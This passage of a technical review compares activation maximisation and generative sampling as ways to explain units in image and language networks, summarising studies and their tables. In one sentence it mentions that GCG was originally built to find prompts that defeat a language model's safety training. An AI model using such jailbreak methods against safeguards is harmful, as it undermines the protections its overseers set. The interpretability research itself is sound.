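Researchers can also test the explained network on photographs made without the prior. Nguyen and colleagues used a generator to find images that a captioning network would describe as a bird sitting on a branch. The search produced branches without birds. This could have been a failure of the generator, so they digitally removed the bird from a real photograph, and the network's caption for the edited photograph still mentioned a bird.

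## Language models, where inputs are discrete

A search over images can raise a pixel's value from 0.50 to 0.51, but a search over text can't make such small changes. A language model's input is made of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and there are no intermediate values between "green" and "red". There are also too many possible texts to try them all. BERT's vocabulary of 30,522 tokens gives more than 10^53 possible inputs of 12 tokens.

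The model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that the later layers process. Gradient ascent can adjust these numbers, but it may end at values that don't match any token's embedding.

### When the best input matches no text

Suppose a vocabulary has only two tokens, "cat" with the embedding (1, 0) and "dog" with (0, 1), and a unit computes s(e) = max(0, 3e₁ + 4e₂ − 4). Among embeddings of length 1, the activation is highest at (0.6, 0.8), where it equals 1. The nearest token to that point is "dog", but the activation is 0 for both "dog" and "cat", so no single token activates the unit.

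In *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) found that optimised embeddings had an average cosine similarity of only 0.24 to the nearest real word embedding, on a scale where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles.

Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, measured how much less strongly real words activate neurons than optimised inputs do. They optimised a one-token input for each of 924 BERT neurons, as a mixture of all the tokens in the vocabulary with unrestricted weights. Because each input was a single token, they could also test every real word. The optimised inputs reached an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.28 for the best real word. For 99.7 per cent of the neurons, rounding the optimised input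 to the nearest word did not give the word that activated the neuron most.

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that single neurons don't encode words. But they used no regulariser and acknowledge that their optimised inputs may be the equivalent of the noise images that unregularised searches produce. A neuron that responds to phrases would also score poorly on any word by itself.

They then optimised groups of neurons together, choosing each group for its strong response to a target word. With 250 neurons, the target was the word nearest to the result in 67 per cent of cases, but with 10 neurons it never was. They recognise that choosing the neurons this way makes the test partly circular, but it shows that the search can end near a real word when the objective is specific enough.

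### Mixtures that narrow to one word

Another approach lets the search begin with mixtures and gradually forces it to choose. Poerner and colleagues used the Gumbel-softmax, the technique that DEXTER later used to choose words for image prompts. For each position in the text, it computes

w = softmax[(log p + g)/τ]

where p holds the current probabilities of the words, g is random noise and τ is a temperature. The input is the average of the word embeddings, weighted by w. Without the noise, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give the same weights at τ = 1, but at τ = 0.1 the first word gets 99.4 per cent of the weight. The noise gives every word a chance of leading the mixture equal to its probability. As the program lowers τ, each position settles on a single word.

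Poerner and colleagues tested this method on Imaginet, a small network trained on image captions, in which one part predicts the next word and another predicts visual features of the scene. The phrases the method found activated their units significantly more than the best phrases in the captions did. Simpler relaxations were not competitive. For a unit that predicts the word "race", the best caption phrase was "finish line at a horse", with an activation of 9.45. The method found "horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they", with an activation of 13.32, which suggests that the unit also responds to motorcycle racing.

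The same technique was much less reliable on BERT. Bäuerle and Wexler (2020), in *What does BERT dream of?*, started each search from one of the neuron's ten most activating sentences in a large collection. One successful run raised the activation from 0.0436 to 0.0570, but many runs ended with a lower activation than they started with. Changing only one word helped but still didn't always work.

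Bäuerle and Wexler traced one failure to the falling temperature. The word "hands" would have activated the neuron most, but it had little weight in the early mixtures, and the search could not return to it later. In another case, the word "for" activated a neuron strongly, but the words with the most similar embeddings did not. A search that starts elsewhere then has little to guide it towards "for", as with a silent unit.

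Bäuerle and Wexler also used the method to reconstruct a sentence from the activations of a whole layer. This worked comparatively well, especially for early layers, so the relaxation probably isn't the whole problem. The search has many numbers to match when it targets a layer, but only one when it targets a single neuron. They describe their results as neither completely reproducible nor predictable, but don't report how often runs agreed.

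### Searching over real tokens

Discrete search avoids the rounding problem because it measures the activation only on real tokens. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) was originally a method for finding prompts that defeat a language model's safety training. It uses the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens, runs the model on each candidate, and keeps the best one.

Testing the candidates is essential because the gradient describes only small changes. For example, if an embedding is a single number e and the activation is e − e², the slope at e = 0 is 1. The gradient therefore predicts that moving from e = 0 to a token at e = 2 will raise the activation by 2, but the activation falls by 2.

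GCG has no reason to choose readable text. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, add a fluency term and maximise

f(t) − λH(t)

where f(t) is the activation for the text t, and H(t) is the cross-entropy, the average of −log p over its tokens. Here p is the probability that a language model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. Perplexity, exp(H), expresses the same quantity on another scale. If every token has a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50.

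Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO) keeps eight prompts of 12 tokens, each with a different λ between 0.1 and 10. In every round, it makes 32 variants of each prompt by replacing one token, then chooses the best of all 256 variants for each λ. Every 30 rounds, it discards all but one prompt to help the search escape local maxima. After 300 rounds, the prompts range from fluent text with low activation to gibberish with high activation.

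Thompson and colleagues ran EPO once on each of six neurons in Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion parameters:

| Neuron | Best activation with perplexity below 100 | Best activation overall | Perplexity of the overall best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2, neuron 0 | 2.59 | 6.71 | 157,000 |
| Layer 7, neuron 1 | 0.22 | 3.41 | 3,100 |
| Layer 12, neuron 2 | 4.95 | 6.78 | 14,600 |
| Layer 17, neuron 3 | 3.03 | 3.62 | 7,900 |
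| Layer 22, neuron 4 | 2.60 | 5.41 | 1,700 |
| Layer 27, neuron 5 | 3.02 | 4.59 | 1,600 |

For comparison, 12-token passages from the Pile, a large text collection, have an average cross-entropy of 3.7, or a perplexity of about 40. A cross-entropy one standard deviation above that average corresponds to a perplexity of about 121. Requiring fluent prompts reduces the layer 17 neuron's activation only a little, but it removes nearly all of the layer 7 neuron's activation. The cut-off exaggerates the layer 7 loss, since another prompt for that neuron reached 1.98 at a perplexity of 112.

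The value of λ determines which prompt scores highest. For the layer 2 neuron, one prompt had an activation of 2.59 and a cross-entropy of 4.40, and another had an activation of 3.93 and a cross-entropy of 5.57. The second prompt scores higher with λ = 1, and the first scores higher with λ = 2.

### The fluency term as a prior

The fluency term makes EPO a search for the mode of a tilted distribution. For a text of n tokens, log p(t) = −nH(t). Multiplying EPO's objective by n/λ, which doesn't move the maximum, gives

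log p(t) + (n/λ)f(t)

This is the log-density of the tilted distribution, up to a constant, with β = n/λ. For 12 tokens, EPO's range of λ corresponds to guidance strengths from 120 down to 1.2. If the length varies, so does β, and a fixed λ no longer corresponds to a single tilted distribution.

Pythia-12B supplied both the neurons and the fluency term, so the explained network was its own prior. Srinivas and Fleuret's objection to class scores doesn't apply here, because adding the same number to all the next-token scores leaves p(t) unchanged, and ordinary training fits p(t) to real text. Thompson and colleagues found that using larger models for the fluency term gives prompts that people understand more easily, but a separate model brings in outside knowledge.

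The most probable texts under a language model can be as unrepresentative as the most probable images under an image prior. Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, warn that selecting for low cross-entropy can favour generic sentences and repeated words. On a sample of their texts, people's fluency ratings correlated at 0.94 with negative cross-entropy, but the measure still fails at the extremes. They therefore accept only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. The upper limit is generous, as it corresponds to a perplexity of about 8,100.

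*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) lets the user set a threshold below which there is no fluency penalty, so the search is not pushed to make sufficiently fluent texts blander.

### Drawing text and measuring the unit

Sampling from the prior is easier for text than for images. A language model computes the probability of every next token, so a program can sample a text one token at a time. Each text is an exact, independent draw from the model's distribution, so there is no need to wait for a Markov chain to mix. A researcher can then run the network being explained on many texts and keep those whose activation f(t) exceeds a threshold, or weight each text by exp(βf(t)) to approximate the tilted distribution.

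However, ordinary text may almost never activate the unit. If a feature is active on one token in 100,000, and we treat tokens as independent, a sample of 10,000 tokens has about a 90 per cent chance of containing no example. A sample needs about 300,000 tokens to have a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one.

Reweighting can't recover texts that the sample lacks, even when they dominate the tilted distribution. Suppose a common kind of text has an activation of 5 and another kind, 100 million times rarer, has an activation of 10. At β = 5, the exponential weight of the rare kind is about 72 billion times that of the common kind, so the rare kind is about 720 times as probable under the tilted distribution. Yet a million draws from the prior would have at most a 1 per cent chance of including it.

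Sampling might miss some of the text that activates a neuron. Neuron 5 in layer 10 of Pythia-12B, for instance, responds to "for example" and "i.e.", but also to "exmaple" and to combinations such as "ie for example", which people rarely write. For this neuron, Thompson and colleagues compared EPO's prompts with the 64 most activating passages in 500 million tokens of the Pile. At a cross-entropy of 4, the prompts reached activations 1 to 1.5 higher.

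In another test, they used random directions in the network's activations as the units. EPO's results were typically 7.5 standard deviations above the mean for random strings of tokens. Assuming a Gaussian, they estimate that matching such a result by chance would take about a trillion draws, though the exact figure is closer to 30 trillion. Real text was much harder to beat than random strings. When they limited EPO to a cross-entropy below 6, a scan of 100 million tokens from the Pile did slightly better. EPO's advantage over scanning real text therefore depends on the unit and on how unusual the text is allowed to be.

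A researcher who already has a description of the feature can sample more efficiently. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) includes one prompt for having a language model write a sentence that matches a feature's description, and another for an unrelated sentence. Comparing the activations for the two kinds of sentence tests the description, but if the description is wrong, the sentences may miss what the feature responds to.

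Beam search extends a set of texts with tokens sampled from the model's predictions, keeps the texts that activate the unit most, and repeats. The selection ignores how probable each text is, so the texts it keeps are not draws from the tilted distribution. Cardoso and colleagues also point out a problem with measuring the activation at the last token. For a feature that responds only to "foo", adding tokens at the end tends to produce "foo foo foo" instead of improving the text before it.

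### How often the searches succeed

Graham and colleagues built a benchmark from 205 sparse autoencoder features of two language models and reported detailed results for the 102 from Gemma 2 2B. They also developed two versions of EPO for cases where a better text requires changing several tokens at once. EPO-Assist periodically uses GPT-4o to rewrite the current prompts. EPO-Inpainting keeps the tokens that activate the feature most, along with some random ones, and uses another language model to fill in the rest.

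The table gives each method's average activation divided by the highest activation recorded in a large text collection. It also gives how often the method's best text activated the neuron more strongly than the best example from that collection. It includes only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9.

| Method | Average relative activation (95% interval) | Features where it beat the collection |
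|---|---|---|
| EPO | 3.11 (2.51 to 3.85) | about 95% |
| EPO-Assist | 3.56 (2.80 to 4.47) | 95% |
| EPO-Inpainting | 3.79 (3.02 to 4.70) | 97% |
| GCG | 2.11 (1.54 to 2.82) | 69% |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.45 (0.36 to 0.53) | 17% |

GPT-4o did poorly although it had a description of each feature and examples that activated the feature. One description was misleading because the feature responded mostly to the number "1". EPO found this, while GPT-4o followed the description.

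The averages need some caution because one of the collection's own examples scored 35, when dividing by the highest activation in the collection should keep them all at or below 1. For at least one feature, the recorded maximum evidently didn't match the one measured in the benchmark. The percentages are less sensitive to this problem because they compare methods on the same feature. They also show that the gains over EPO are uncertain. EPO-Inpainting beat EPO on 60 per cent of features, with an interval from 50.5 to 69.6, and the interval for EPO-Assist against EPO includes 50.

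The results also depend on how the program turns a feature's activations into one number. The table uses the highest activation on any token. When Graham and colleagues used the average over the whole text instead, EPO-Inpainting beat the collection on only 50 per cent of features, EPO on 67 per cent and GCG on 75 per cent.

GPT-4o did better than EPO on a different task, which was to edit a sentence in a short story so that the model would predict a chosen word later on. GPT-4o was given the word and beat EPO on 87.5 per cent of the stories. In 8 of the 20 stories that Graham and colleagues checked by hand, EPO had inserted the target word into the sentence. Such an edit achieves the objective but reveals little about how the story's meaning affects the prediction.

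Cardoso and colleagues also tested features of Gemma 2 2B. They found that the starting prompt strongly affected whether GCG found a highly activating text, and that prompts optimised in parallel often gave very different results. ADAPT therefore begins with several separate beam searches and then replaces tokens, choosing half the replacements by gradient and half from the model's own predictions. The groups of prompts don't compete at first, so one that does well early can't displace the others. Cardoso and colleagues report that ADAPT consistently outperforms GCG, EPO and a beam search across layers and feature types.

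Thompson and colleagues measured stability across restarts by running EPO 60 times on the "example" neuron with different random prompts. The highest activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, or from 0 to 8.6 among prompts with a cross-entropy below 5. Final activations varied much less between starts in Xiao and Kreiman's generator search for images.

The variation also affects the explanation. Nearly all the prompts with activations above 5 contained phrases related to examples, but many other texts produced activations up to 5. A researcher who ran EPO once and reached an activation of only 2.4 could easily conclude that the neuron detects something else.

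Thompson and colleagues attribute some of these failures to words made of two tokens. Replacing either token alone may make the text less fluent without raising the activation, even if replacing both would help. Their later work added insertions and deletions, but Graham and colleagues still found that EPO often gets stuck.

### A prior over internal activations

The activations inside a language model are continuous, so a diffusion model can learn their distribution directly. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained such models on one billion activation vectors, each recorded at one token of web text. They call the method a Generative Latent Prior (GLP). For Llama 8B, each vector holds 4,096 numbers from a middle layer.

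Luo and colleagues use GLP to improve steering, which adds a direction to the network's activations to make its output express a concept. Strong steering can produce activations unlike any that occur naturally, and the output may then become repetitive or nonsensical. GLP mixes the steered activation with an equal share of noise, then removes the noise in 20 steps. This makes the activation more like natural ones while keeping much of the intended concept.

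The tests covered 500 sparse autoencoder features of Llama 8B, and a language model judged the output. At the same level of fluency, the text expressed the intended concept more strongly with GLP than without it. GLP improved steering towards three personality traits in the same way.

GLP's internal units can also help identify concepts. In each of 113 classification tasks on Llama 8B, Luo and colleagues chose the single unit that best separated two groups of texts. The average score was 0.87 for GLP's units, 0.82 for the language model's neurons and 0.76 for sparse autoencoder features, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

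GLP does not solve the problem of finding text that activates a feature. A sampler could combine GLP with the feature's activation to draw realistic vectors that activate it, but nobody can read those vectors, and a given vector may not correspond to any text. GLP also models each token's activation separately, so it does not describe how the activations in a sentence relate to one another. To find out what GLP's own units respond to, Luo and colleagues searched real text for the passages that activated each unit most.

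## What direct comparisons have measured

For an image network, a researcher can compare activation maximisation and a sampler on the same unit. The most direct test of stability would be to repeat each method from many random starts and measure how alike the images are. A researcher could also check whether people describe the images in similar words, whether the images activate another network or a brain, and whether they help people predict what else will activate the unit.

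Most evidence about restarts covers only one method at a time. Bladon and Bent judged five restarts per brain region by eye, and Xiao and Kreiman measured how much XDream's final activations varied, but neither team ran a sampler. Erhan and colleagues ran both methods on the same networks in 2009 and compared the pictures by eye. More recent comparisons measure things other than variation across restarts.

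### Whether raters see a clear concept

Zhou and colleagues compared three methods on 100 randomly chosen sparse features of the image network DINOv3. The methods were MACO, which searches for a maximum, DiffExplainer, which searches for a prompt, and EnergyDPS, their own diffusion sampler. They tuned each method to roughly match the activation of the four ImageNet photographs that activated the feature most. The average activations were 16.5 for MACO, 15.3 for DiffExplainer and 16.2 for EnergyDPS, so differences in activation probably don't explain the results.

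Four people and two AI models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite, looked at each set of four images without knowing which method had made it. Each rater wrote a short description of what the images had in common and rated how clear the shared concept was, from 1 (not visible) to 4 (very clear). The table also gives two automatic scores of image quality, QualiCLIP and NRQM. Higher is better in every row except the variance of descriptions, where lower values mean closer agreement.

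| Measure | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity, four people | 1.92 | 1.95 | 2.92 |
| Clarity, GPT-5.4 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
| Clarity, Gemini | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |
| Variance of descriptions | 0.2917 | 0.2643 | 0.2505 |
| QualiCLIP | 0.423 | 0.326 | 0.579 |
| NRQM | 4.49 | 6.75 | 6.78 |

All four people gave EnergyDPS the highest average score, but they disagreed about how much better it was. One person scored it 0.13 above MACO. Another scored it 2.55 above MACO, which they gave an average of 1.02, almost the lowest possible score. Without that person, the average gap between the two methods falls from 0.86 to 0.30.

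Those gaps come from the individual scores, which don't quite match the published averages. The plain means of the four people's scores are 2.02 for MACO, 1.79 for DiffExplainer and 2.88 for EnergyDPS. These means put MACO above DiffExplainer, the reverse of the published order, but EnergyDPS is still well ahead.

A poor clarity score also doesn't necessarily mean that a method is unstable. MACO could score badly because its four images show different subjects, which would be a failure of stability, or because they all show the same subject in a form nobody can recognise.

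To measure agreement between descriptions, Zhou and colleagues converted each one into a vector with CLIP's text encoder and calculated how widely the vectors for a feature were spread, giving more weight to descriptions with higher clarity scores. If the vectors have length 1 and all six count equally, a variance of 0.2917 means that two raters' descriptions have an average cosine similarity of 0.65, and a variance of 0.2505 means 0.70. The difference is small, and they give no margin of error for it.

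Raters can also agree because their descriptions are vague. "An animal with a pattern" might fit dozens of features, so it would help to know how similar the descriptions of different features were. Since all six raters saw the same four images, their agreement can't show whether a second set would have led to the same description.

### Image quality and the choice of baselines

Zhou and colleagues report an NRQM score of 6.78 for EnergyDPS on the 100 features, almost the same as DiffExplainer's 6.75 and well above MACO's 4.49. In their text, however, they describe EnergyDPS's score as comparable to MACO's and higher than DiffExplainer's. That description fits one of the two features they report separately, which seems to respond to wings. On that feature, EnergyDPS scored 8.86, MACO 8.16 and DiffExplainer 3.89.

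Quality scores of this kind favour methods that use a generative model. Fel and colleagues left such methods out of their own benchmark because a learned prior inevitably makes the images look more natural.

A learned prior doesn't guarantee a high score, though. DiffExplainer uses Stable Diffusion, which Zhou and colleagues consider a stronger generator than the diffusion model in EnergyDPS. Yet it had the lowest QualiCLIP score, and human raters found its images no clearer than MACO's. How a method steers its generator evidently matters too. In the one example they show from DEXTER, which restricts the search to real words, the best image for the wing feature had an activation of 1.4, while the other methods reached about 15.

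The ratings cover only one layer of DINOv3, the 20th in its second stage. Zhou and colleagues repeated the quality scores on features from layers 5 and 25. In layer 5, EnergyDPS scored 0.719 on QualiCLIP and MACO scored 0.444. In layer 25, their QualiCLIP scores were nearly equal, at 0.4283 and 0.4274, but EnergyDPS still scored much higher on NRQM.

Zhou and colleagues' baseline may also differ from Fel and colleagues' MACO, which keeps the strength of each spatial frequency in the image fixed. Zhou and colleagues expand the name as "Masked Augmentation-Consistency Optimization" and describe optimising pixels directly for 1,000 steps. If their code matches this description, the high-frequency artefacts in their MACO images came from a search without the constraint that defines MACO.

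They didn't test VITAL, whose images were much easier to recognise than MACO's in the experiments by Görgün and colleagues. They also don't report ratings for the photographs that set the target activation, so a reader can't tell whether EnergyDPS explains a feature better than four well-chosen photographs would. EnergyDPS is faster than searching for those photographs, however. On one H100 graphics processor, scanning ImageNet for the best photographs took 4,252 seconds per feature, while generating a single image took 48 seconds with MACO, 96 with EnergyDPS and 217 with DiffExplainer.

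### Small changes in the required activation

Zhou and colleagues tested small changes in the required activation on a toy problem. Its prior is four round clusters of points on a plane, and a point's activation depends only on its direction from the centre. Raising the required average from 6 to 6.08 shifted the hard cut-off's distribution by 0.0319 and the tilted one by 0.0147. Raising it from 5 to 5.08 shifted them by 0.0168 and 0.0126, so the size of the tilted distribution's advantage depends on the required activation.

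The hard cut-off models the selection of dataset images, not activation maximisation, so the result gives no reason to think a sampler is more stable than a search.

A further toy test did include a search, started from many random points. At each of three average activations, EnergyDPS stayed closer to the prior than the search did. But the search's regulariser rewarded a larger second coordinate without limit. Because the prior's clusters are centred at 2 and −2 in each direction, such a regulariser will tend to pull points away from them. Using the prior's log-density as the regulariser would have made the comparison fairer.

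### Transfer to another model

An optimised image may exploit quirks of the network it was made for. One way to check is to show the image to a different network that is supposed to contain the same unit. This is usually difficult because separately trained networks have no matching units. Models of recorded neurons avoid this problem because two models can predict the same neuron's responses even if they work differently inside.

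Pierzchlewicz and colleagues used two kinds of model of macaque V4 neurons. The Gaussian model takes its features from a network trained to classify photographs and reads them at a fixed location for each neuron. The Attention model learns its features from the neural recordings and can change where it reads them depending on the image. For each kind, they used two separately trained groups of five models. They generated images with one group, then measured the predicted responses to them in the other group of the same kind and in a group of the other kind.

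The comparison used 90 neurons, chosen at random from those whose responses both kinds of model predicted reasonably well. The table gives the average predicted response to images from gradient ascent and from energy-guided diffusion.

| Images made with | Tested on | Gradient ascent | Energy-guided diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian model | Gaussian model | 11.43 | 11.76 |
| Gaussian model | Attention model | 5.51 | 6.53 |
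| Attention model | Attention model | 7.59 | 10.56 |
| Attention model | Gaussian model | 4.42 | 5.50 |

The difference is statistically significant in every row except the first. On the other kind of model, the diffusion images produced responses 19 per cent higher in one direction and 24 per cent higher in the other.

The diffusion images lost a smaller share of their response than the gradient ascent images in only one direction of transfer. For images made with the Gaussian model, the response fell by 52 per cent with gradient ascent and by 44 per cent with diffusion. For images made with the Attention model, it fell by 42 per cent with gradient ascent and by 48 per cent with diffusion. In that second direction, the diffusion images still produced the higher response after transfer because they started from a higher one. The two kinds of model may respond on different scales, so these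 percentages are only a rough guide.

The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of a learned prior from that of the random noise in the diffusion process. The diffusion method had both, while gradient ascent blurred its gradients but had no learned prior. The prior alone might explain the better transfer. Running gradient ascent with the same diffusion model as its prior would separate the two effects.

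For every neuron and method, Pierzchlewicz and colleagues made three images from different seeds and kept the one with the highest response. The averages therefore describe the best of three runs and don't show how much the runs differed. They also made no new recordings from animals, so the table shows how well the images transfer between models of neurons, not whether they activate real neurons.

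The choice of model also affected the images. Those made with the Attention model usually showed the same preferred pattern as earlier images made by gradient ascent with the Gaussian model, but the pattern was about 10 per cent smaller on average. The two models therefore give slightly different estimates of the pattern size a neuron prefers.

Diffusion was also faster in this study, taking 46 seconds per image compared with 219 for gradient ascent. In Zhou and colleagues' study, however, the sampler took twice as long as the search. Running time evidently depends more on the number of steps and the size of the networks than on the choice between searching and sampling.

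### Optimised images in a brain scanner

Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, tested optimised images on people using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures brain activity indirectly through changes in blood flow. Their model passes an image through the classifier Inception V3 and predicts the response of each voxel, a small volume of the visual cortex, as a weighted sum of about 78,000 activations. They fitted the weights to scans of people watching film clips.

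They then used activation maximisation, with 2,500 updates, to make images for five brain regions: the early visual area V3 and areas associated with objects (LO), faces (FFA), bodies (EBA) and scenes (RSC). For both people tested, four of the five regions responded more strongly to their own images than to those made for other regions. The difference was statistically significant in the face, body and scene areas for one person, but only in the face area for the other.

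In a further experiment, four people viewed images made from the average predictions for four others. V3, the face area and the body area responded significantly more to the images made for them. The scene area showed a smaller difference, which was not significant. The images therefore reflect something different brains have in common, not just quirks of the people whose scans trained the model.

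This is stronger evidence than a predicted response, because the model could be wrong about images unlike the film clips. But the experiment compared images optimised for different regions, so it shows that the images are selective, not that they activate a region more than photographs do. It also didn't include a sampler, so it can't show which method produces images that transfer better to a brain.

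### Predicting which photograph activates a unit

An image that produces high activation, even in a brain, may not explain anything to the person looking at it. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this by asking people to predict activations. In each trial, a person saw reference images for one channel of Inception V1, an image classifier, and then chose which of two new photographs would strongly activate that channel.

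The reference images were either optimised images, made with the method from *Feature Visualization*, or photographs from ImageNet. In the main test, ten participants saw nine images that activated the unit most and nine that activated it least. They chose correctly in 82 per cent of trials with optimised images and 92 per cent with photographs; guessing would give 50 per cent. They were more confident with photographs and answered about 3.7 seconds faster.

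When Borowski and colleagues repeated this test with 23 other people, accuracy was 72 per cent with optimised images and 91 per cent with photographs. With only one strongly activating reference image, it was about 64 per cent with an optimised image and 73 per cent with a photograph, so adding images raised accuracy more for photographs. People familiar with such networks did no better than others, and units that looked especially easy to interpret gave only slightly better results than randomly chosen ones.

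The task may seem to favour photographs, since people had to make predictions about other photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that an explanation is mainly meant to show how a unit behaves on natural images. That is reasonable for many uses, but the task does not measure whether an optimised image reveals a response missing from the photograph collection. The two photographs in each trial also came from opposite extremes of activation, which makes the choice easier than it would be for a typical pair.

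Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, set a harder task. One supposed advantage of optimised images is that they separate what causes a unit's activation from what merely appears beside it. In photographs, a dog's eyes nearly always appear with the rest of its face. Someone who knows that a unit responds only to the eyes should be able to predict that hiding them will lower the activation more than hiding the ears.

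Each participant saw two copies of a photograph that strongly activated the unit, with a plain square covering part of each copy. In one copy, the square was placed to lower the activation as much as possible, and in the other, to keep it as high as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. Five groups of 50 people, recruited online, saw different reference images.

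| Reference images or rule | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Optimised images | 67% |
| Photographs, blurred photographs, or photographs with optimised images | 66% to 67% |
| Rule: choose the copy that hides less of the main object | 63% |
| Rule: choose the copy whose square hides a more uniform area | 63% |

Optimised images helped a little, but no more than photographs. Combining the two didn't help further, and neither did blurring everything in the photographs except the most important part. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online participants, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the participants' low scores.

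The task itself is limited because a square of fixed size may cover only part of what the unit responds to, and some photographs contain several parts that it responds to. People did better when the two squares had very different effects on the activation. Accuracy varied much more between units than between types of reference image, so the average is a poor guide to accuracy on any particular unit.

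Later optimisation methods may help more. MACO images multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.5 in the test by Fel and colleagues, which also used covered photographs, compared with about 1.4 for optimised images in the test by Zimmermann and colleagues. But Fel and colleagues tested class units, which are probably easier to recognise than the hidden channels in the other study.

Zimmermann and colleagues also measured whether people made the same choices, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. If each person chooses the left and right copies equally often, a kappa of 0.4 means they agree in 70 per cent of trials. No average kappa was higher than 0.40, and people who saw optimised images were relatively inconsistent with one another, so seeing the same optimised images didn't always lead people to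 the same conclusion about the unit.

Neither study tested images from a sampler. Sampled images look more like photographs, so they may be easier to learn from, but not necessarily. The photographs in both studies were real images chosen for how strongly they activated the unit, while a sampler can add details that the unit ignores. Both tasks would work with sampled images, and Zimmermann and colleagues gave each group only one type of reference image partly so that others could add new types later.

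### Different paths through the network

If a network processes optimised images differently from photographs, those images may be a poor guide to how its units respond to photographs. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) tested this on the class units of Inception V1. If an optimised image for "cat" shows what makes photographs of cats activate the cat unit, the image and the photographs should also activate many of the same units in earlier layers.

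For each layer, they ranked the activations produced by two images and calculated the correlation between the rankings. They then rescaled the result so that 1 is the average similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the average similarity between photographs of different classes. An optimised cat image that scores 0 is therefore no more similar to a cat photograph, in that layer's activations, than an aeroplane photograph is.

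The optimised images scored close to 0 for similarity to photographs of the same class through roughly the first two thirds of the network, and their scores rose only in the last third. The low scores extended to layers that respond to parts of objects, where a good picture of a cat should share something with real cats. Low scores in the earliest layers might be harmless, since these layers respond to colours and edges, which an optimised image need not copy.

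Geirhos and colleagues conclude that optimised images don't explain how a network processes natural ones. They recommend using optimised images to suggest ideas about a unit but not to confirm those ideas. They also show that someone with access to a network can alter its optimised images almost at will while barely changing how the network behaves on natural images.

Their test covers only the method from *Feature Visualization*, on the last layer of one network. Researchers could easily apply it to images from EnergyDPS, which would probably score higher, but partly because the diffusion model makes them resemble photographs. Real photographs of the class score 1 by definition, even if most of their content has no effect on the unit. Geirhos and colleagues therefore treat a low score as a reason to distrust the images, but do not treat a high score as proof that they are reliable.

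### What a maximum can reveal

Geirhos and colleagues also prove that even a perfect search would leave a great deal unknown. Suppose someone knows which inputs give a unit its highest and lowest activations, and what those two values are. If they know nothing else, they can predict the activation for another input by guessing the midpoint of the two values, with an error of at most half the unit's range.

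The proof shows that no way of interpreting the maximum and minimum can guarantee a smaller worst-case error, even for someone who knows that the unit belongs to a neural network. For any unit, another possible unit has the same maximum and minimum but behaves so differently elsewhere that any prediction must fail badly for at least one of the two.

If both inputs range from 0 to 1, a two-input unit with activation 3x₁ + 4x₂ has its lowest activation, 0, at (0, 0) and its highest, 7, at (1, 1). A unit with activation 6x₁ + x₂ has the same extremes at the same points. But at (1, 0), the first unit's activation is 3 and the second's is 6, so someone who saw only the extremes couldn't tell whether the activation at (1, 0) was closer to the maximum or the minimum.

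Knowing more about the function helps only if it narrows the possibilities a lot. The two extremes of a straight-line function of one input determine everything in between, but a weighted sum of two inputs is already too flexible, as the example shows. A known limit on how fast the activation can change helps only if it is low.

This result is about guarantees, so optimised images can still be useful in practice. People in the study by Borowski and colleagues did much better than chance using them. Researchers also usually know more than a single maximum, because they look at several local maxima and the units in neighbouring layers.

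Generative sampling can show what a feature responds to below its maximum activation. Zhou and colleagues generated images at increasing activations for a DINOv3 feature that seems to respond to tennis. At lower activations, the images showed green surfaces with court-like lines, often without a ball. As activation increased, the ball became prominent and the background varied more. Activation maximisation would probably have revealed the response to the ball but not to the court.

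In principle, a complete tilted distribution contains far more information than a maximum. Rearranging its definition gives

s(x) = (1/β) log[q(x)/p(x)] + constant

wherever the prior p(x) is above zero. Someone who knew p, q and β exactly could therefore calculate the difference in activation between any two plausible images. A handful of samples from an approximate sampler comes nowhere near this, and the proof by Geirhos and colleagues doesn't say how well such a handful would do.

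### The missing experiment

To compare stability directly, a researcher would explain the same units with both methods, match the activations, repeat each method from many random starts, and measure similarity the same way for all the images. Sixty restarts per unit would probably be enough to find a kind of image that only 5 per cent of starts produce.

Both methods should use the same diffusion model as their prior, so that any difference comes from searching or sampling, not from the images each prior allows. DiG-IN shows that a search can run inside a diffusion model. The researcher should match the activations by adjusting the strength of the prior rather than by stopping the search early, because unfinished runs would add differences of their own.

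The researcher should take the similarity measure from a network that neither method uses, and use it to compare images of different units as well as images of the same unit. A good sampler's images should vary when a unit responds to several things, so the researcher should also split the 60 runs into two batches of 30 and check whether each method produces the same kinds of image in similar proportions in both batches.

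At the speeds Zhou and colleagues report, 60 restarts each of MACO and EnergyDPS on 100 features would take about 240 hours on one H100. Adding a search inside the diffusion model would take longer, but many research groups could still run the whole experiment.
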